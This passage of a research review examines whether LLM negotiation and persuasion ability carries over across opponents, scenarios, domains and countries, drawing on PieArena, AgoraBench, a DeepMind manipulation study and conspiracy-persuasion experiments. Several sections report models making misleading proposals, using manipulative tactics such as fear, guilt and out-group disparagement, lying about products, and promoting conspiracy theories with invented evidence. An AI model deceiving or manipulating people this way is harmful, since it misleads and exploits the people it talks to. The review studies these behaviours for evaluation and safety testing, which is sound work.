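Wang and colleagues also point out that this second model reached a deal with a copy of itself in only 46.2 percent of games. That is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because two bargainers who have learned to hold out may deadlock with each other while still doing well against other opponents.

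A better check compares the trained and untrained models against the same new opponent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this possible in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over Amazon products against a seller built on the same base model. The buyer's reward is its share of the surplus, with 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.766 against the training seller and 0.408 against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not trained against.

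This looks like a loss of almost half. But the untrained buyer also did worse against GPT-5.4, scoring −0.274 instead of 0.013. Training therefore added 0.75 against the familiar seller and 0.68 against the new one, so about 90 percent of the gain survived. (The paper also gives 0.408 as the buyer's share on closed deals. Both figures can't be right, because a quarter of the negotiations with GPT-5.4 ended without a deal. If 0.408 is the share, the reward was about 0.31 and 77 percent of the gain survived.)

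Some of this gain comes from staying within budget. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in about 10 percent of negotiations with the training seller, and the trained one almost never did, which should help against any seller. Liu and colleagues also told the seller to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer, and training added 0.71, 0.66 and 0.49 respectively. The gain was smallest against the seller that refused nearly every offer, and no tested buyer won much from it.

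The tactics a model learns through RL depend on what works against its training opponent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent that trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B learned to make misleading proposals, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Another agent learned to cooperate by training against an opponent that rewarded cooperation and punished exploitation.

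Training against several opponents, which Bergemann and colleagues recommend, didn't work when Wang and colleagues tried it. Their task was a telephone sales call in which the model tries to get a customer to accept further contact on the messaging app WeChat. They counted how many of 500 simulated customers, played by GPT-5.5, agreed in at least one of three calls. A 9-billion-parameter seller trained against DeepSeek alone succeeded with 84.6 percent. One trained against three different models succeeded with 64.2 percent, barely above the 62.8 percent for the same seller without any RL.

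Training the seller and the customer together, each with its own reward, raised the figure to 89.6 percent. The customer becomes harder to persuade as the seller improves, so a trick that works early may later fail. But Wang and colleagues tried only one mixture of opponents, and a different one might have done better.

### Price bargaining with private limits

The sellers in Tabacof and Joglekar's study could always gain by agreeing, but in the price bargaining that Bergemann and colleagues studied, each party knows only its own limit, and sometimes no price is acceptable to both. Bergemann and colleagues trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with SFT on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself and with RL against GPT-4.1. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

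SFT raised the models' share of the surplus on closed deals in every case, but in most cases they closed fewer deals. The 14B seller's share against GPT-4.1 rose from 39 to 58 percent, while its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 percent. RL then reversed both changes, bringing the share back to 40 percent and the deal rate to 99 percent.

Share times deal rate is roughly the percentage of the surplus won per feasible negotiation:

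| Model and role | GPT-4.1: untrained | after SFT | after RL | o3-mini: untrained | after SFT | after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 15.7 | 35.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 28.6 | 8.1 |
| 8B seller | 26.0 | 42.5 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 36.6 | 17.9 |
| 14B buyer | 22.7 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 12.3 | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| 14B seller | 38.3 | 28.6 | 39.8 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 36.1 |

SFT had similar effects, good and bad, against both opponents, neither of which appeared in the transcripts. This is decent evidence that imitation taught something general. The gains after RL were too small to properly test whether they carried over. In seven of the eight cases the final model was within 2 points of where it started, and the one larger gain, 4.7 points, was against the unfamiliar o3-mini.

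Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A model earns no outcome reward for walking away or for accepting a price beyond its own limit, so RL encourages closing deals without discouraging bad ones. When no acceptable price existed, the 8B seller still made a losing deal with o3-mini in 4.0 percent of cases before training, 0.25 percent after SFT and 6.5 percent after RL. The difference between 16 losing deals out of 400 before training and 26 after RL could be chance.

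The tests also show how the models performed at different valuations, although these came from the same ranges as in training. Against o3-mini, the untrained 14B buyer won only 4.7 percent of the surplus on closed deals when its limit was in the lowest fifth, and 26.5 percent when it was in the highest. SFT shrank this gap from 22 points to 9, and RL widened it back to 22. Bergemann and colleagues infer that SFT taught the model to scale its offers to an item's value instead of memorizing prices. That seems right, but the result doesn't show how the model would perform with values outside the training range.

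### Used cars and other new goods

It is also unclear how many of the goods in that test were new. Bergemann and colleagues set aside about 268 listings for testing but used at least 400 in their tests, so some probably came from the training set. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on 802 products, and it scored its 0.766 on 128 others.

The new products came from the same catalogue, though, and the buyer's main tactic, a very low opening offer, hardly depends on what is for sale. Given a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70, the trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30.

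Tabacof and Joglekar went a little further by withholding a whole category, used cars, from training. Their sellers trained on eight other kinds of deal, including job offers and company acquisitions. This table compares the gains on all nine kinds with the gains on cars alone. Bold marks the two car gains whose 95 percent intervals exclude zero.

| Seller | Standard rate: all | Standard rate: cars | Tripled rate: all | Tripled rate: cars |
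|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.001 | +0.006 | +0.037 | **+0.059** |
| 4.5B | +0.023 | −0.003 | +0.089 | +0.042 |
| 12B | +0.063 | **+0.032** | +0.076 | +0.020 |
| 31B | +0.078 | +0.008 | +0.080 | +0.006 |

Each car figure comes from 128 negotiations, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03, and more for some sellers. A real gain of 0.02 would therefore usually look the same as no gain. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of negotiations, so doubling them would reduce it from 0.03 to about 0.02, and reaching 0.01 would take nine times as many. Tabacof and Joglekar had planned to double the test if the largest seller's result was unclear, which it was, but they decided against it because of the cost.

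Training probably did help the 31B seller less with cars than it did overall. At the standard rate, the interval for its gain on cars runs from −0.019 to +0.037, well below its overall gain of 0.078. But that may not be because cars were new. The untrained 31B model already scored 0.638 on cars, compared with 0.542 overall, so it had less room to improve. Cars also evidently differ from the other products in ways unrelated to this training. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which had none of it, were about equal as sellers on the eight familiar products, yet Claude led by 0.068 on cars. Withholding each product from training in turn would separate these explanations, but running more car negotiations would not.

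Even a clear success on used cars would be weak evidence of generalization, because the used-car contract has the same structure as the others. It mixes terms that divide value with terms worth trading, and the rules and message format don't change. Training at the tripled rate taught the 12B and 31B sellers to open by proposing terms. The 12B seller did so in 77 percent of negotiations, up from 2 percent, and the 31B seller in nearly 100 percent, up from 26 percent. They can do that with any product once they have read the list of terms. A change of structure can make a learned habit useless or harmful, as Hua and colleagues found with their six games. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers always spoke first and never had a better alternative to a deal. A buyer who opens the bidding, or a second buyer with an offer, would test them harder than an unfamiliar product.

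## Do models that do well in one negotiation scenario do well in the rest?

A model that is far stronger than other models in one negotiation scenario tends to stay ahead in others. Among models of similar overall strength, the order changes greatly between scenarios, and some reversals are large.

### Four GPT models on six games

A small example comes from Hua and colleagues, who ran four OpenAI models on the same six games as their trained specialists.

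| Game | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.653 |
| CaSiNo | 0.559 | 0.499 | 0.488 | 0.491 |
| Craigslist | 0.746 | 0.607 | 0.577 | 0.540 |
| Job Interview | 0.590 | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| Calendar | 0.702 | 0.573 | 0.643 | 0.673 |
| Marketplace | 0.985 | 0.767 | 0.727 | 0.804 |

On Craigslist the order is 5.5, 5.1, 5.2, 4.1. On Marketplace it is 5.5, 4.1, 5.1, 5.2. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orders are. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* models it equals

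1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the differences are 0 for GPT-5.5, 1 for GPT-5.1, 1 for GPT-5.2 and 2 for GPT-4.1. Their squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Four models are too few to conclude much from this, since 9 of the 24 possible Marketplace orders would give a correlation of 0.4 or higher. Still, 0.4 is lower than one might expect for two price games when training on either one greatly improved play in the other.

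GPT-5.5 comes first in four of the six games and second in the other two. The correlation between games, averaged over all 15 pairs, is 0.45, but it falls to 0.10 without GPT-5.5. So one clearly stronger model accounts for most of the agreement between games, and the other three models have no stable order. Some of them may be too close to rank, since all four models' scores on Deal-or-No-Deal lie within 0.018 of each other.

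### PieArena's single skill number

PieArena compares more models. Zhu and colleagues screened 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. Of those, 149 walked away in all six attempts at a site sale where no deal could satisfy both sides. Only 20 of the 149 reached a valid deal in all six attempts at a job negotiation with several issues. The researchers then removed unstable models and near-duplicates and added some newer models, ending up with 13, all released by the end of 2025.

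The benchmark includes over 25,000 transcripts. Its rankings come from contests between different models in three scenarios:

- Hire Talent: a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a job offer with seven issues.
- IP License: an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so a large bonus suits both.
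- Service Quote: a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job.

In each scenario, every model plays each of the 12 others six times in each role, which makes 144 negotiations.

Zhu and colleagues turn the results into skill numbers with a ranking model. If models *i* and *j* take the first and second roles in scenario *s*, the expected share of the surplus for *i* is

σ(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ* + γ*x* + φ*ₛ*),

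where σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier to score the division games, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The θ terms are the two models' skills, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a skill of 0 by definition. The term γ*x* adjusts for who speaks first, with *x* = 1 if *i* does and −1 if *j* does. The last term, φ*ₛ*, adjusts for the advantage of the first role in that scenario.

In Service Quote, γ is −0.158 and φ is 0.477. Between two equally skilled models, the one in the first role is therefore expected to get σ(−0.158 + 0.477) = 58 percent of the surplus if it speaks first, and σ(0.158 + 0.477) = 65 percent if it speaks second. A researcher who ignored roles could easily mistake this advantage for negotiating skill.

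When Zhu and colleagues pool all three scenarios, they assume that the skill gap between two language models is the same in each. Their pooled skill estimates are −0.043 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.222 for GPT-5, so Opus should get about 43 percent of the surplus against GPT-5 in every scenario, leaving aside roles and speaking order. But they also fit each scenario separately, and those estimates imply that Opus would get 55 percent in Hire Talent, 54 percent in IP License and 31 percent in Service Quote, so the pooled prediction is off by more than 10 percentage points in all three.

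Zhu and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives, and theirs predicted held-out results best, with an average error of 14 percentage points. But all four alternatives also give each model a single skill number, so the comparison doesn't test whether a single number can describe a model's skill.

### How the order changes between scenarios

The separate fits do allow a test. This table gives each model's rank when it plays unaided, then its rank when all the models use a planning scaffold (described below).

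| Model | Hire Talent | IP License | Service Quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 → 8 | 2 → 3 | 11 → 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 → 2 | 10 → 7 | 7 → 5 |
| GPT-5 | 3 → 1 | 8 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 → 9 | 9 → 10 | 12 → 12 |
| Grok 3 | 5 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 9 → 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 → 7 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7 → 4 | 12 → 12 | 13 → 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 → 10 | 11 → 8 | 4 → 10 |
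| Grok 4 | 9 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 → 11 | 4 → 9 | 6 → 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 → 12 | 5 → 6 | 3 → 7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 12 → 5 | 7 → 11 | 10 → 9 |
| o4-mini-high | 13 → 13 | 13 → 13 | 8 → 6 |

For unaided models, Spearman's correlation is 0.22 between Hire Talent and IP License, 0.24 between IP License and Service Quote, and −0.10 between Hire Talent and Service Quote. A model's Hire Talent results therefore barely predict how well it haggles with a contractor in Service Quote.

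Zhu and colleagues divide the scenarios into single-issue and multi-issue. Pooled results from the two multi-issue scenarios have a correlation of 0.33 with results from Service Quote, which is negotiated on price alone. The division fits some models well, notably Claude Opus 4.5, which is near the top in both multi-issue scenarios and eleventh in Service Quote. But model rankings in the two multi-issue scenarios are no more similar to each other than rankings in IP License and Service Quote are, which suggests that the number of issues is not what matters most.

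With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these does. The true correlations could be moderately positive or close to zero.

The ranking of models can change even between near-identical scenarios if the measured outcome is different. In SnyderMed, another job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues paired each model with a copy of itself and measured how much of the possible surplus the pair created. Pairs of business students created 87 percent on average, and GPT-5 created 96 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model at claiming surplus in Hire Talent, but it created only 80 percent in SnyderMed and ranked eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.25.

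### What a planning scaffold does to the ranking

Before each message, the scaffold has the model privately summarize the offers so far and infer what the other side wants, then plan its next move. Zhu and colleagues report that this helps weaker models catch up, especially in multi-issue negotiations, where ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh and Grok 3 Mini from eleventh to eighth.

In the separate rankings, these two models gained ground mainly in Hire Talent, where Grok 3 Mini rose from twelfth to fifth and ERNIE from seventh to fourth. In IP License, ERNIE stayed twelfth and Grok 3 Mini fell from seventh to eleventh. In Service Quote, Grok 3 Mini rose one place, while ERNIE stayed last and fell further behind the reference model. Every model had the scaffold, so a model could play better and still drop if its rivals improved more. But the benefit of the scaffold evidently depends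 on the scenario too.

The scaffold results also help test whether noisy scores explain the low correlations between scenarios. If noise were the main cause, the ranking within a single scenario should also be unstable when the models play it again with the scaffold. The correlations between the unaided and scaffolded rankings are 0.57 in Hire Talent, 0.66 in IP License and 0.81 in Service Quote, while the highest correlation between scenarios with the scaffold is 0.43. Changing the scenario therefore reorders the models more than adding the scaffold does.

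### GPT-5 against trained students

A ranking also depends on the opponents. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine model variants bargain over a set of items with each other and with simple programs. The Gemini and Claude models in particular showed weaknesses against one rigid, tough program. PieArena's skill scores come from play against 12 other language models, and a different set of opponents might produce a different ranking.

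Zhu and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5, against students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. In Main Street, a property sale where only the price is open, they analysed 68 deals, and GPT-5 used the scaffold in half of them. It took 60.3 percent of the surplus on average and clearly beat the students both with and without the scaffold. Its share was 58 percent without the scaffold and 62 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

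GPT-5 with the scaffold did not outperform the students in Hire Talent. Over 40 deals, it took 46.2 percent and the students took 53.8 percent (with a 95 percent interval of 44.5 to 62.9 percent for the students' share), a gap that isn't statistically significant. Yet scaffolded GPT-5 ranks first among the 13 models in both Hire Talent and Service Quote, the price scenario closest to Main Street. Leading other models in two scenarios didn't give it the same advantage over people in both.

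The number of issues is only one possible reason. The students had received coaching on multi-issue bargaining just before Hire Talent, which they did at home as a final assignment. GPT-5 was also always the buyer in Main Street, while the researchers balanced the roles in Hire Talent. If being the buyer was as much of an advantage as having the better role in Service Quote, GPT-5 would have beaten an equally skilled opponent by about 62 to 38.

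### Six parties at the table

Models' results are also only partly consistent across negotiations among more than two parties. In Scoreable Games, a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024, six copies of a model represent parties with different interests in a building project and negotiate five issues over 24 rounds. The group succeeds if the final proposal satisfies at least five parties, including two with a veto. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran three models 20 times on each of the five games and compared their results with the original ones for GPT-4. The figures are success rates in percent.

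| Model | Base game | Base game, reworded | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 86 | 65 | 70 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 95 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Mistral-Small | 80 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 55 |

Mistral-Small almost matched GPT-4 on the base game, succeeding in 80% of runs, but never succeeded on Game 3, where the other three models did well. That drop is too large to be chance, though some of the smaller differences could be, because a success rate measured over 20 runs has a standard error of up to 11 points.

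Pollo and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support using the benchmark to compare models objectively. That warning is fair for any single game, but the rankings in their table are fairly consistent across games. GPT-4 and Qwen take the top two places in four of the five games, and the average correlation between games is 0.58. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the first two games have identical payoffs. GPT-4's scores also come from the original evaluation code, which contained errors that could inflate success rates.

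Pollo and colleagues also tried 16 versions of the instructions for the base game, each telling the model to think through different things before it spoke. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 percent, while Qwen's stayed between 80 and 95 percent. They warn that the choice of instructions could reverse a comparison between two models. That didn't happen here, because Qwen was at least 20 points ahead in all 16 versions, but it could well have happened with two models whose success rates were closer.

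The five games are also less varied than they look, because all of them are about construction projects. Pollo and colleagues generated ten more games with the benchmark's own prompt, and those were all about construction projects too. Even if models rank similarly across these games, that doesn't show the ranking would hold in a salary negotiation.

### Nine markets, with wide and narrow gaps

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgoraBench, a set of nine settings in which one model buys consumer goods, such as cameras and drones, from another. The market conditions vary across the settings, while the rest of the task stays much the same. One setting is a plain sale of a single product. The other eight allow deception and come in four types: deception alone, a monopoly seller, payment by instalments, and a seller with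 a bad reputation. Each type has one version with a single product and another with four to choose from.

The buyer's score, MERIT, is a weighted combination of the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first offer, and how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted. The weights come from people's choices between pairs of negotiations. A failed negotiation scores 0.

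Oh and colleagues first tested five older models in all nine settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in six and never lower than third. Gemini 1.5 Flash came last in seven and fourth in the other two. The ranking of the middle three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed from setting to setting. GPT-4o came first in the plain sale and last in two of the multi-product markets. The average correlation between settings is 0.52 for all five models and −0.08 for the middle three. Dropping the best and worst models after seeing the results exaggerates this contrast, but the pattern is the same as with GPT-5.5 in the six games.

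Six newer models, ranging from the small open model gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5.1, rank much more consistently across scenarios. Their average scores in the single-product and multi-product markets have a rank correlation of 0.89, and random orderings would produce a correlation at least that high only one time in 60. The top two models swap places between the two kinds of market, and so do the bottom two.

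This figure is much higher than PieArena's for several reasons. The six models differ more in ability. PieArena screened out most of the weak models before ranking the rest, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. The markets are also much more alike than PieArena's scenarios, because the model is always a buyer haggling over a price, even when it can switch to another product. Finally, averaging over four or five markets evens out the peculiarities of each.

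The narrow range can't explain everything, though. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have similar pooled skills, but their expected split in Service Quote is 31 to 69. o4-mini-high is last by a clear margin in both multi-issue scenarios but ranks in the middle on price. It also behaves differently across scenarios, with an AI judge counting about 6 false claims per 100 messages in multi-issue play and 47 in Service Quote. Differences this large look like real strengths and weaknesses in particular scenarios.

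It is harder to tell from PieArena how much the correlations reflect general ability, because 129 models failed the job-negotiation screening and were never ranked. If the weaker ones had played all three scenarios and finished near the bottom each time, the correlations would have been higher, but the order of the 13 ranked models would have been just as unstable.

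## Does persuasive power hold across topics and countries?

Language models can change people's minds on many topics and in several countries, but the size of the effect varies widely. Some of that variation comes from how researchers set up each test. The broadest evidence is a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026. It tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

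### Nine experiments with one model

Every participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as ending a tax break for private schools in the UK or replacing Indian farm subsidies with cash. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one that was stronger or faster and one that had fewer risks.

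The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side. The other two groups chatted with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to move them towards one side. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

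Afterwards participants gave their view again. For those who started neutral or on the persuader's side, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. For those who started on the other side, a belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint.

Each domain also had two tests of behaviour. In the first, participants could make a commitment in principle by signing a petition in the policy experiments or asking to consult an adviser in the other two. In the second, they could donate their bonus money to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of their preferred supplement, depending on the domain. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

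### Finance first, health last

This table gives the odds ratios for Gemini against the cards. A value of 1 means Gemini did no better than the cards, and bold marks values whose 95 percent interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | **4.76** | **1.46** | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | **3.53** | **1.39** | **0.73** |
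| Belief flipped | Explicit | **3.44** | **2.10** | **1.42** |
| | Non-explicit | **3.05** | **1.83** | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.20 | **1.34** | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.16 | **1.25** | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | **1.52** | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | **1.38** | 1.25 | 1.02 |

Health ranks last in all eight rows. Finance ranks first in six of them, and policy ranks first in the other two. In one case, Gemini strengthened people's beliefs about health supplements significantly less often than the cards did.

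The differences between domains are much clearer for beliefs than for actions. In the four rows on behaviour, the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain every gap between domains.

### How much depends on the cards

An odds ratio of this kind depends on how well the cards worked, and they worked much better in some domains than in others. These are the percentages of people whose beliefs strengthened or flipped:

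| Outcome | Domain | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit | Gemini, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Flipped | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent). Finance has the higher odds ratio, 4.76, because its cards strengthened only 17 percent of beliefs. If the health cards had also strengthened only 17 percent, the odds ratio for health would have been 7.0.

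Flipped beliefs are better evidence that Gemini was especially persuasive about finance. It flipped 65 percent of beliefs about finance, more than in either other domain, and the finance cards were about as effective as the policy cards. Explicitly steered Gemini also flipped more beliefs about health than about policy, but the order of those two again depends on the cards.

The raw percentages don't rank the domains fairly either, because some people would have changed their answers without any persuasion, and perhaps more of them in one domain than another. A group that read nothing between its two answers would have shown how many, but there was none, so it is impossible to tell whether the health cards were unusually persuasive or people's opinions about supplements were unusually likely to change. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were written as focus group reviews,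 which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' arguments on the finance cards or the summaries of search results on the policy cards.

The behavioural tests aren't equivalent either. Investing a bonus that might double is more attractive than giving it away, and 52 percent of the finance control group invested, while only 12 percent of the policy control group donated. Asking to see a financial adviser is also an odd measure of manipulation, since a cautious person might do it to check what the chatbot said.

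Still, Gemini seems to have been a worse persuader in health. Participants rated the non-explicitly steered version's knowledge on a five-point scale, giving it 2.78 in health, 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. They also found it more repetitive on health topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in health safeguards may have made it stick to the information in its instructions.

Outright refusal is an unlikely explanation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things and found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But a model can comply and still argue cautiously. Gemini may also have had little to say about the supplements, which were invented for the experiment, whereas it could draw on years of public debate about rail projects or facial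 recognition. The funds were invented too, but general arguments about risk and diversification apply to them.

### The UK, the US and India

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on all four outcomes in all three domains. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in only 5 of 12. (In the paper's text, 9 of 14 UK–US comparisons showed no significant difference, but its table lists 12, of which 7 showed none.) In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves, both in principle and with money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. On policy, Americans' beliefs strengthened more often than Britons', and they also donated more often.

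These comparisons don't show that Gemini was more persuasive in one country than in another, because they pool the people who talked to Gemini with the people who read cards. Suppose 50 percent of the Gemini group and 40 percent of the card group sign a petition in one country, and 30 and 20 percent do in another. If the groups are the same size, the overall rates are 45 and 25 percent, even though Gemini added 10 points in both countries. Separate odds ratios for each country would show whether Gemini's effect differed, but the paper reports them only for the three countries combined.

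The topics also changed from country to country. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, which did not come up in the other two countries. The British and American experiments shared one policy, live facial recognition by the police. Topic can't explain all the differences between countries, because the paper lists a single set of health supplements, yet India differed from both other countries on all four health outcomes.

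A model's apparent nationality seems to matter less, at least to Americans. Liu and Hinrichs (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models...*, had 403 US adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Both were GPT-4o, and both argued against the participant's initial position. Before the debate, participants reported less human-like trust in the "Chinese" chatbot, but it changed their attitudes about as much as the "American" one.

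### More manipulation, similar results

Explicit steering changed Gemini's tactics far more than its success. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to check Gemini's responses for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and turning people against an out-group. They found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

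The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where the two versions had almost the same effect. The explicitly steered version strengthened 56 percent of beliefs and flipped 49 percent, compared with 55 and 46 percent for the other version. It persuaded 40 percent of people to sign a petition, and the other version persuaded 39 percent. About 15 percent of people in each group donated. None of these differences is statistically significant, so on policy, how often a version used the tactics was a poor guide to how well it persuaded people.

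Explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs in finance, and in health it both strengthened and flipped more, with 55 percent of beliefs flipped compared with 41 percent. Manipulation may not have been the reason, since participants in health also rated the explicitly steered version as more knowledgeable (3.32 compared with 2.78), and nobody counted the tactics it used there.

Of the tactics Akbulut and colleagues could examine, some were associated with more belief change and others with less. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

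The counts are also uncertain, because the judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set of difficult ones. When another language model played the participant, the share of Gemini's responses with a manipulative tactic rose to 64.5 percent under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering.

### Does success in one domain predict success in another?

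King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the study, that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The study supports the narrower claim that the size of Gemini's advantage over the cards in one domain is a poor estimate of its size in another. Even this matters for safety testing, because a developer that tested only health would have thought the model much less persuasive than a developer that tested only finance would have.

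But this study tested only one model. Testing whether success in one domain predicts success in another usually means comparing how several models rank in each, and the ranking can stay the same even when the size of the effect changes. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models and found no significant increase in manipulative efficacy. Results for each of those models in each domain would allow a proper test.

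Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, did compare several models across tasks, though without human targets. They ran six models through five simulated tasks, with a sixth added later:

- In a bargaining task, a model could overstate how much it valued a shared resource.
- In a debate, it argued for the false side of a claim before a panel of three AI jurors, with Claude Opus 4.7 arguing for the truth.
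- In a village game, it could take from a common pool while others contributed.
- As a seller, it answered a buyer's questions about a product that might be defective.
- On a committee, it had a hidden tie to one of the candidates.

The researchers ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each task when the instructions permitted it. The rank correlation averaged 0.055 across ten pairs of tasks. It was −0.54 between the debate and sales tasks, where the most manipulative debater was the least manipulative seller. With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be chance, so the average is more informative. If the rankings were unrelated, the average would be within about 0.14 of zero roughly two times in three. The result therefore fits unrelated rankings well and is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to manipulate.

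The main factor that made models manipulate more also depended on the task. In the sales task, it was product quality, because honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale. In bargaining, it was the size of the penalty for lying.

However, this evidence is mostly about how models tend to behave, rather than how well they can persuade. Only the debate measured whether the model changed anyone's mind, and its audience was other AI models. Contributing little to a common pool isn't persuasion. A model could be honest as a seller and selfish in the village game, yet still be equally persuasive about finance and health when instructed to persuade.

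### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories give a better comparison of models, because they use human participants and vary little except the side the model takes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

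The study did not include a no-persuasion control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. It therefore measured effects as changes from each person's starting point, so they don't depend on how persuasive a set of cards happened to be.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version, used in the second experiment, did about as well, with changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. On average, both models persuaded about equally well in either direction. In the first experiment, however, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

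In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which greatly weakened its ability to promote a theory but not its ability to argue against one. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really argue for it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when it did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64 percent as much as the ordinary version did.

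The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence. Three of them persuaded people in both directions. This table gives the average movement in the intended direction, in points:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

The models' order reverses completely between promoting conspiracy theories and debunking them. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six, and Grok's scores are too close to Claude's to separate the two. But the contrast between Claude and Gemini is unlikely to be chance. Claude was ahead of Gemini by 7.1 points on one task and behind by 8.2 on the other, a swing of 15.3 points, about three times its standard error. Anyone who had measured only how well these two models promote conspiracy theories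 would have chosen the wrong one as the better debunker.

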